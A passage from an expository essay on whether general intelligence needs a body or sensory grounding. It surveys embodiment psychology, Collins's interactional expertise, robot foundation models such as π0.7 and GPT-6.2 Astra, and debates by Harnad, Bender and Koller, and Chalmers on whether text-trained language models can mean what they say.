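Dreyfus directed his regress argument at programs that store facts separately from the rules for using them. A trained network has no such division. When a transformer processes a question about a tray of cups, attention gives some words more weight than others, in a way that training has already shaped. It does not apply a rule about fridges in order to ignore the fridge. In this respect, learned states avoid the objection much as Dreyfus said people do, because what matters stands out from the start.

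The taxi network even organises its map in a way he might have liked, grouping places by what one can do there. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar internal patterns. Vafa and colleagues had treated this kind of grouping as a sign that networks learn shortcuts instead of the real structure. Beckmann and colleagues found that it also makes the network more robust, because if it confuses two corners that allow the same turns, its next move is still legal.

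A network that has no rules of relevance can still misjudge what is relevant. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of those picked on the last day are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell for every model tested, in the worst case by 65 per cent. Those models were far weaker than today's, but they had the same basic design, so the design alone did not solve the problem of relevance.

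Dreyfus's worry about generalisation has held up better than his regress argument. Many patterns fit any set of examples, and a network can settle on one that people would never choose. In the orbit experiments, Liu and colleagues steered the network to Newton's pattern by choosing how much of the past it could use. Dreyfus would have said that they were still supplying the sense of relevance. But the Othello network learned to distinguish pieces as "mine" and "yours" without help, when the researchers were looking for black and white.

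## Does general intelligence need a body?

The Dreyfus brothers expected that a network would need something like a human body to generalise as people do. Many psychologists and philosophers also call thinking "embodied", but they use the word for three different claims:

- Weak embodiment is the claim that having bodies like ours shaped the way people think.
- Strong embodiment is the claim that some human thinking consists partly of what the body does, so the brain doesn't do all of it.
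- The necessity claim is that nothing without a body could be generally intelligent.

Only the necessity claim rules out intelligent machines without bodies. Weak embodiment concerns where human abilities came from, and a machine might acquire the same abilities in another way. Strong embodiment concerns how people exercise those abilities. Someone who adds by counting on her fingers does part of the sum with her hands, but a calculator gets the same answer without hands.

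If general intelligence includes physical work, the claim that it needs a body is true but trivial, since a machine can't cook without some way to hold a pan. Engineers could still train the machine on text and attach an arm afterwards. The claim is more interesting if it means that a machine without a body could not reach the intelligence that even non-physical tasks require. Experiments on people with ordinary bodies can test weak and strong embodiment, but not this version of the claim.

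### Kittens, sentences and smiles

An experiment with kittens provides a good example of weak embodiment. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum, and a pivoting bar carried the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walkers later put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they avoided what looked like a steep drop. The riders did neither, though they caught up after about two days of running free in the light. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites this experiment as evidence that interaction shapes cognitive abilities. The experiment shows that kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight, but that skill is very different from reasoning.

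For language, the best-known evidence was the action-sentence compatibility effect. People hear or read a sentence such as "Art handed you the pen" or "You handed Art the pen", and indicate that it makes sense by moving a hand towards their body or away from it. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak found that people respond faster when the movement matches the direction in the sentence. In their first experiment the difference was 155 milliseconds, about 9 per cent of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. They concluded that people understand such sentences partly by simulating the action with the brain's motor system.

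Eighteen labs later repeated one version of the experiment, with Glenberg and Kaschak among the collaborators. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the labs found a reliable effect and that the combined estimate was essentially zero. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to be interesting. Other versions might still work, but the psychologist Megan Papesh had already failed to find the effect in eight of nine experiments. According to *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022), even a real effect might come from the last words people hear, such as "to you", rather than from the meaning of the whole sentence.

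Some other famous findings have done no better:

| Finding | Original result | Later attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in the direction a sentence describes speeds up the response | 35 people, about 9 per cent | 1,278 people, about zero |
| Holding a pen in the teeth, which forces a sort of smile, makes cartoons seem funnier | 92 people, 0.8 points on a ten-point scale | 1,894 people, 0.03 points |
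| Standing in an expansive pose raises testosterone and risk-taking | 42 people, both rose | 200 people, neither rose, though they felt slightly more powerful |

A few findings have survived. In 2022 Nicholas Coles and colleagues tested 3,878 people in 19 countries and found that copying a smile from a photograph makes people report feeling a little happier, although the pen method again gave no clear result. Rolf Zwaan and Diane Pecher confirmed in 2012 that after reading about an eagle in the sky, people recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. People apparently picture what they read, but it is harder to establish that the picturing is part of understanding. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have suggested that the brain's motor and sensory activity might be a result of understanding rather than part of it, much as a trained dog salivates when it hears a bell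 but doesn't need the saliva to hear it.

Strong embodiment has better support from tasks in which people use their bodies to help them think. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found in 1994 that Tetris players often turn a falling shape on the screen to see whether it will fit. Choosing and pressing the button takes about 300 milliseconds, while imagining the turned shape takes about a second. People also remember more of a list while explaining a mathematics problem if they are free to gesture. Both findings suggest that using the hands can reduce the mental work a person has to do, but a computer with enough memory doesn't need that help.

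### People who have hardly moved

Two studies suggest that people can understand an action without ever having been able to perform it. In 2010 Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 people with Möbius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth, and found that they recognised facial expressions about as well as other people did. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. These five recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements as well as a comparison group did.

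Speech gives the same result. In 1962 Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak because of a motor disorder present from birth. The boy understood English well. He could follow complicated instructions, and he could answer questions about a story by nodding or shaking his head.

More general evidence comes from spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Without modern treatment, children with the more severe forms never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave a reasoning test to 96 children and adolescents with the disease. Their average IQ was about 110, compared with 107 for their healthy siblings and 104 for an unrelated group. The sample included milder cases, and studies of babies with the most severe form are smaller and less consistent.

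These results count against the idea that human-level reasoning requires ordinary movement. Stephen Hawking is the usual example, but a poor one, because he had an ordinary body until he was 21. The results count less against the claim that general intelligence needs a body. All these people could feel, most could see and hear, and all had brains that had evolved to work with bodies. Hubert Dreyfus and Harry Collins argued at length about how little of a body is enough.

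### Dreyfus and Collins on Madeleine

Their main example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and at 60 had never used her hands, so she couldn't read Braille. Other people had read to her all her life, and Sacks found her eloquent and exceptionally well read. Collins argued in 1996 that she must have acquired her common sense almost entirely through conversation. If so, a machine might need a place in human society much more than it needs a body.

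Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body in the ways that matter. Her body had an inside and an outside, other people could move it around, and she had physical and emotional feelings. This let her share other people's world to some extent.

Collins thought Dreyfus had conceded most of the argument, since a body of that kind is so much less than the skilful, active one in Dreyfus's earlier work. Collins argued that a community's language depends on its members' bodies. If everyone had been like Madeleine, nobody would have invented the vocabulary of tennis. But one person with very little body can learn that vocabulary from the others. Collins called this "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to do it.

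Collins tested the idea on himself. As a sociologist, he had spent decades talking to physicists who search for gravitational waves, but had never done their work. In 2006 he and a physicist answered seven questions about the field, and nine other specialists tried to tell which set of answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins's. He and his colleagues also found that colour-blind people could pass in written conversation as people with normal colour vision, because they had heard others talk about colours all their lives. People without perfect pitch, who have rarely heard that kind of talk about pitch, could not pass as people with it.

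Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Collins relied on his own body more than he admitted. He had been lifting, pushing and measuring things since childhood, and could draw on that experience when physicists talked about mirrors and vibrations.

The objection is fair when applied to Collins's experiment on himself, but a language model has never lifted anything, has no feelings that we know of, and lacks even the inside and outside that Dreyfus credited to Madeleine. Yet it can discuss tennis and interferometers competently, which is evidence that an individual learner doesn't need even Madeleine's body to acquire interactional expertise. This doesn't count against Collins's claim about communities, because nearly all the text came from people with bodies. Collins himself argued in 2018 that deep learning had not made machines members of a society, and that they would fall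 short of human fluency until it did.

### Plans, notebooks and software agents

A separate idea, situatedness, is that thinking depends on continuous exchange with particular surroundings. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known case for it in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). One of her examples is a canoeist above some rapids who plans to keep left, pass between two rocks and then move right. The plan helps the canoeist start in a good position, but in the rapids the canoeist has to respond to the current from moment to moment.

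Suchman had filmed people at Xerox using a photocopier with an "expert" help system. The system compared what people did with a plan it had assumed for them, but it could detect only a few events, such as someone pressing a button or opening a cover. Sometimes people did the wrong thing in a way that happened to fit the plan, and the machine led them further astray. At other times they did everything right but took the next message to mean they had made a mistake. A human helper in the room could have seen and heard what was going on.

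Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in "The Extended Mind" (1998), arguing that parts of a person's surroundings can be part of their mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and trusts without question. Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that something can affect thinking without being part of it.

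Neither argument does much to weaken computational accounts of thinking. Clark and Chalmers reason as functionalists, since they count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because of what it does. And Otto can find the museum whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

A modern software agent seems to be situated without being embodied. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message, searches the files for the cause, makes a change and runs the program again. Like the canoeist, it can start with a plan and drop it when the results are unexpected. It can also observe far more of its surroundings than Suchman's photocopier could, because they are mostly text. But these surroundings are unusually easy to work in, since files generally stay as they are while the agent thinks and it can often undo a mistake.

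Some people would also call such an agent embodied. Paolo and colleagues define as embodied anything that perceives, acts on and learns from its environment, including a router that adapts to the traffic on a telecommunications network. This definition makes it much easier to accept that general intelligence needs a body, but that claim is then no longer a reason to prefer robots to software. Paolo and colleagues excluded the language models of 2024 because these learned mainly from fixed datasets rather than from their own interactions.

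### How a language model came to move an arm

Brooks's early robots connected sensors to motors with hardly anything in between. Most robots that do household tasks today have a large trained network between the two, often one that began as a language model. Williams (2026) traces the history in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to split a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", but separate software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder part.

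The following year, Google took a model that could already handle text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, took an instruction and a camera image as input and produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Researchers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model. The largest version had 55 billion weights and could issue only one to three commands a second.

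A more recent model, π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, is smaller and faster. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe in *π0.7* how they adapted a vision-language model with 4 billion weights and added an "action expert" with 860 million. Training adjusts the network π to make the movements in the data as probable as possible:

maximise E[log π(a | o, C)]

Here, a is a short sequence of future movements, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, and C is the prompt. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 small movements, about one second of motion on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these, then gets a new set based on the latest camera images.

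Much of the robot data is poor, and a network trained on both good and bad attempts would produce something in between. Ai and colleagues therefore include in the prompt a quality score from 1 to 5 for each attempt and whether the robot made a mistake. When running the robot, they always ask for a 5 and no mistakes. The prompt can also include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, generated by another network that learned from web data how to make images.

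### Robots in places they have never been

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation a bigger challenge in robotics than dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of them than the company's earlier models. It also folded shirts with a pair of long, heavy arms for which it had no laundry data, about as well as skilled human operators who were controlling those arms remotely for the first time.

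Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest test in homes in September 2026. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had robots running its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They completed 56 per cent of trials, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, or 237 of 420 according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The scoring was strict, since a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by 腾讯科技, a Chinese technology news service. But Figure had already trained the robots to do these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new.

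General-purpose language models have also started to control robots directly, by looking at camera images and writing code or giving positions for the gripper. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised a task five times with a simulated humanoid, then tried it in ten new scenes. Between practice and test it kept only the notes and code it had written, rather like Otto with his notebook. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported that the same model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time on 16 tasks with two real arms, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in that test.

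The averages hide large differences between tasks. The first two rows below come from a report by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), and the others from Artificial Analysis:

| Task | Robot and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | Real arm, GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | Real arm, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| Walk to a goal without disturbing a package | Simulated humanoid, all models | Every attempt |
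| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack | Simulated humanoid, all models | 5 of 90 |
| Put laundry in a washing machine | Simulated humanoid, all models | Not a single item |

These systems can reach a position fairly easily, but they have much more trouble when success depends on contact, force or soft materials. They are also slow. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. Such pauses matter more in physical tasks than in work on a file, because an object such as a cup can fall while the model is thinking.

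Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Another year of progress at the pace since September would raise the success rate to nine in ten, but at the pace of the last two years it would reach only about a quarter. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for handling objects in a new test that takes place in real workplaces and includes jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, according to a November headline from 新浪科技. No system is yet close to passing Marcus's test of working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

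### What text and video can teach a robot

Brooks's robots had no texts or videos to learn from, but there is now strong evidence that both help. The cleanest comparison is Figure's, which tested Helix 2.5 against a model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without Helix 2.5's earlier training on a huge collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model completed 9 per cent of the trials, while Helix 2.5 completed 56 per cent. Helix 2.5 did not start from a language model, so the improvement came from the recordings and not from text.

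Ai and colleagues provide evidence that web data can help a robot do a task for which it has no examples. Their robots had often moved food from a fridge to a microwave, but had no examples of the reverse. To move food from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7, the model controlling the robots, needed generated pictures of what to aim for, which drew on images and video from the web.

Playground found that language models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models (1 would mean the two rankings were identical).

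A body can therefore learn much from the experience of other bodies, as Collins's argument about communities would suggest. This weakens the case that a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it from the beginning. LiYuan describes an example in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) that also bears on the argument that algorithms can't find new uses for things. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it. One demonstration doesn't prove much, since the researchers had still chosen the goal, but the robot did find a use for the banana that isn't obvious.

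### Is physical skill one more domain?

Paolo and colleagues argue that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards general intelligence. They say that an agent that acts can gather its own data as its surroundings change and learn what causes what, while a model trained on fixed text only picks up correlations. They also think that language models do not "care" about truth, and that an agent concerned with its own continued existence would learn to value truth. This resembles the argument from self-maintaining organisms. Finally, they point out that every known form of intelligence is embodied.

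The argument about causes is the strongest, but it only supports the need to act and see the results, which software agents also do. Paolo and colleagues could reply that acting in software is a poor way to learn about physical causes, and the dishwasher results support this. Intelligence in nature comes with a body, but this is weak evidence about what is possible, because until recently every known intelligence was also made of living cells.

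The opposing view is that physical skill is one more domain to learn, like law or chess. Morris and colleagues roughly agree. They hold that physical skill makes a system more general, but their definition doesn't require it. Chong Zhang, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton disagreed, saying that a model like Astra is slow to react and too large to run on board a robot.

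Training a network on robot experience should improve its reasoning about subjects unrelated to robots if bodies are a source of general understanding, whereas it should mainly improve physical skill if that is a separate domain. A fair test would be to train two networks on equal amounts of data, include robot experience for only one, and compare them on problems in planning or mathematics.

The evidence so far is indirect and mostly favours the separate-domain view. In 2023, training on images and robot data made Google's PaLM-E models worse at generating language. The version with 12 billion weights lost about 87 per cent of its performance, and the version with 562 billion lost about 4 per cent. Language models also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, more than a year before the recent jump in their ability to control robots.

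Playground suggests this jump came from developers training their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating for robot control is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, which makes its odds of beating a given rival about nine times higher than predicted. Google's Gemini 4 improved a great deal at coding between two versions but only a little at controlling robots. A network can evidently get much better at one of these skills without getting much better at the other.

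## Can a system trained on words know what the words are about?

A language model that is good at coding but poor at handling objects may have mastered words without connecting them to anything. The grounding of a word or an internal state is whatever connects it to the thing it is about.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who can't read Chinese looks up one string of characters and finds only more characters, however many entries they follow. An adult might just manage to learn Chinese as a second language this way. Codebreakers have deciphered unknown scripts, but they could draw on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and that a computer that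 only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

His solution was to connect some basic words to the senses. A system would learn to detect the features that horses share and other animals lack, and "horse" would name whatever set off the detector. He thought neural networks were good candidates for learning such detectors. The system could then learn other words from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one.

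Few words need a direct connection to the things they refer to. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Harnad's group drew dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. These networks are full of circles, as when "big" means "large" and "large" means "big". The group looked for the smallest set of words that would break every circle, so that a reader who knew those words could learn all the others from definitions. That set was about 1 per cent of the dictionary. A system trained only on text lacks a direct connection even for those words.

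### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the same worry to language models. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they argued that a system trained on text alone cannot learn the relation.

In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for comments, and the octopus can only send "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that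 way to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful advice, because it can't connect the words to sticks or bears.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models did much better. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that language models often gave plausible answers about coconut catapults, and they rewrote the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch.

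Bender and Koller's prediction about performance therefore looks wrong. They thought more text would not help, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network that has learned a general method doesn't have to memorise replies, just as the Othello network didn't have to memorise games. A language model has also read many accounts of ropes, sticks and bears, whereas the octopus had read only two people's messages.

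They could answer that today's chatbots are trained on more than text. They explicitly exempted systems whose training data includes information about meaning, and developers now also train language models on images, people's ratings and the results of running code. This answer preserves their principle, but it also means the principle no longer applies to the leading systems.

Bender and Koller's own programming example shows how hard it is to find text that is only form. They imagined a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and expected it to be unable to work out what a new program would do. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes tests, which specify what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers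 had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

They also discussed systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. The alternative would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language.

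### Could anything think without senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reconstructs the general argument behind such criticisms roughly like this:

1. Genuine thought requires senses.
2. Language models have no senses.
3. So language models do not genuinely think.

One could answer that text input is a sort of sense, or that the argument doesn't cover models that also process images and sound, but Chalmers mainly attacks the claim that thought requires senses. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, but he made an exception for angels. The exception matters because the argument about machines depends on a claim about every possible thinker, but most of the evidence concerns people.

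In the eleventh century the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his sight covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. The floating man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", which has never had senses or even mental images. No human example exists. Helen Keller could touch, taste and smell, and a person born with no senses would probably never learn to think.

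Chalmers therefore argues that we can coherently imagine an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He takes whatever we can coherently imagine to be possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment, tools or the body, including his own theory of the extended mind. Each theory is plausible as a claim about some thoughts but much less plausible as a claim about all of them. For example, the concept of red may well depend on vision, but there is little reason to think that the concept of two does.

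Being able to imagine something may not show that it is possible. People could once imagine water without hydrogen, which turned out to be impossible. Chalmers accepts that scientists might similarly discover a hidden essence of thought that requires senses. A machine without that essence might then do something that resembles thinking in every other respect, which he calls "schminking". He replies that such a machine would be on a par with a thinker, which is enough for anyone forecasting what machines can do.

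A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp redness, pain or dancing. It could have a mathematical idea of space, but perhaps not the ordinary one that comes from perception. It could not think about Barack Obama, except through a description such as "the person with these characteristics", because nothing would connect it to him.

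Text supplies that last connection. The name "Obama" appears in newspapers partly because of what Obama did, so a thinker that can read is causally linked to him through other people's writing. People think about Aristotle in the same way. Chalmers adapts Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. If two identical reading machines learned "water", one from people here and the other from people there, the word would refer to a different liquid in each case, solely because their text came from different places.

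Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking, but not that they do think, since there are other objections to that.

### Which connection to the world matters?

NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* announced a public debate on the question in March 2023. Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that language models do need sensory grounding. Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argued that they don't. The sides were closer than these answers suggest. In his slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) agreed that some sorts of understanding need senses, such as understanding redness or how to ride a bicycle, but denied that thinking in general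 or good enough performance on cognitive tasks needs them.

Part of the trouble is that researchers use "grounding" for different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which one can illustrate with the word "dog":

- Referential grounding connects the word to actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to internal images of dogs, or to other traces of perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
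- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. His solution was sensorimotor, but an internal image of a dog is another thing inside the system, and we still have to explain what makes it an image of a dog. Adding a camera to a language model therefore wouldn't be enough by itself.

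The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and developers reward it for saying Canberra instead. Training then strengthens the internal states that lead to the new answer, which is right because of a fact about Australia. On this account, those states represent that fact. The account also explains how a state can be mistaken, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

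A weakness of this example is that raters can reward only what they believe. If they all thought the capital was Sydney, training would favor that answer. Automatic checks depend less on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough alone, as when a network trained on lists of game moves comes to track the state of the board.

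Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Another critique, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it was such evidence. On their view, a system can have a state that is about dogs without understanding anything. This result is modest, but it removes one reason to think that text-only training must fail.

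In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad admits to being surprised by what ChatGPT can do and says that nobody fully understands how it does it. He still thinks that it doesn't understand what it writes. People learn many words from definitions, but they learn some of the words in those definitions from experience. ChatGPT has only the verbal part, which he calls parasitic on other people's direct grounding. He suggests that regularities in very large amounts of text may make up for some of what is missing, for example because sentences together partly mirror the structure of the things they describe. He would test for grounding by checking whether a robot's actions, as well as its words, were indistinguishable from a person's.

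### What people born blind know about colour

These arguments concern what text could teach in principle. People blind from birth offer some evidence about what it teaches in practice, since they learn about colour largely from what other people say. John Locke thought they could not really understand colour.

In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a child blind from birth who began to use words like "look", "see" and "green" at about the same age as sighted children. She understood some of them in a way that fit her blindness. When told to look up, she reached up with her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back.

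Blind adults know that orange is more like red than like blue. *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, by Trott, describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults two questions about various objects. The first was what colour the object commonly is, and sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did. The second was how likely two examples of the object, such as two bananas or two books, are to be the same colour, and the two groups did equally well. Both groups expected two fire engines to match, because their colour has a purpose, and thought two pairs of trousers were less likely to match.

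Some blind participants in one study said that polar bears are black, to absorb heat in the cold. Polar bears have black skin but not black fur, and the answer shows that the participants had worked out the colour from what they knew about animals and climate. Kim and colleagues found something similar in 2019, when they compared 20 blind adults with sighted adults on the appearance of animals. The groups agreed fairly well about size, shape and texture but not about colour. Sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind people don't just memorise descriptions. A more recent experiment, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Bright colours serve a purpose for some of these objects, such as a book of fairy tales, but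 not for others, such as painkillers. It too concludes that people use their ideas about causes to learn about appearance from language.

These results show that someone can understand a good deal about colour without ever having seen it. They don't show what a system with no senses could learn, because blind people have bodies and other senses. The things blind people most often get wrong are arbitrary facts, such as that bananas are yellow, which a language model can easily pick up from text.

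### Colours and directions in text

Researchers have looked for the same knowledge in systems that learn only from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' internal patterns for colour words with a standard map of how alike colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to have similar patterns.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids of numbers in which a single 1 marked a position, along with the right word for each, such as "left". Then they tested the models on positions and words missing from the examples. The largest version of GPT-3 did well even when they rotated all the directions, which changed the direction each word referred to but kept the relations between the words the same. It did badly when they assigned the words at random. The model had therefore learned how directions relate to one another, and a few examples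 were enough for it to apply those relations to a new grid. The researchers got similar results with colours, using numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue.

Text can also convey this knowledge indirectly. *Learning about color from language* used word embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear with. The embeddings predicted which adjectives blind and sighted English speakers associate with each colour. The information came mostly from indirect links, in which a colour and an adjective rarely appear together but often appear with the same other words. Embeddings trained on fiction predicted the associations best, and did so better than GPT-4.

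These results all concern how colours and directions relate. A system could get every relation right and still be unable to identify the colour in front of it. Bender and Koller made this point with a photograph of dogs, asking how many were jumping. To answer, a system needs some way to take in the picture, however much it has read about dogs.

### Where models and people differ

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made the most systematic comparison. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 English words by thousands of people. The ratings covered seven general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six senses, and actions with five parts of the body. For "flower", one question was how much people experience it by smelling. Xu and colleagues gave four language models nearly the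 same instructions and compared their ratings with those of individual people. The table shows on how many features there was no sign that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another:

| Features | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 general | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 sensory | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 motor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

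In total, the models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on general features, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how concrete the words were. But the models' ratings captured some information about the body. GPT-4's ratings for actions with the hand or arm correlated at 0.66 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness.

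At first the models answered that they had no body and couldn't rate such experiences, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The test therefore measures how well these models, which date from 2023, predict what people report. The models did especially poorly on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in words, or that ideas about movement may depend more on having a body. Better data could fix the first problem.

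Xu and colleagues also examined whether images had helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with vision, including how easy something is to picture. The strength of that association explained about 70 per cent of the differences in improvement between features, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM.

This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, failed on every sensory feature. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models how similar various colours, sounds and tastes are. The answers resembled people's for every sense tested, and GPT-4's training on images gave it no particular advantage on colour.

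Images seem to have helped even less with reasoning. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without its ability to process images, and both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. On the mathematical part of a graduate admissions test, the version with vision scored 163 out of 170 and the other 157. Chalmers suggests that such small advantages may come from information in the images that the text lacked. He would expect a powerful model to do about as well without pictures if the same information were put into words.

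### Language as a compressed model of the world

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that language is a compressed model of the world built up over many generations, which would explain why text teaches so much about things outside it. Each vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that somebody once found useful, and learning them is much easier than inventing them. Children easily learn number words, for example, though hardly anyone could invent them. Deaf adults who grew up without number words have trouble keeping track of exact quantities, even though everyone around them used numbers.

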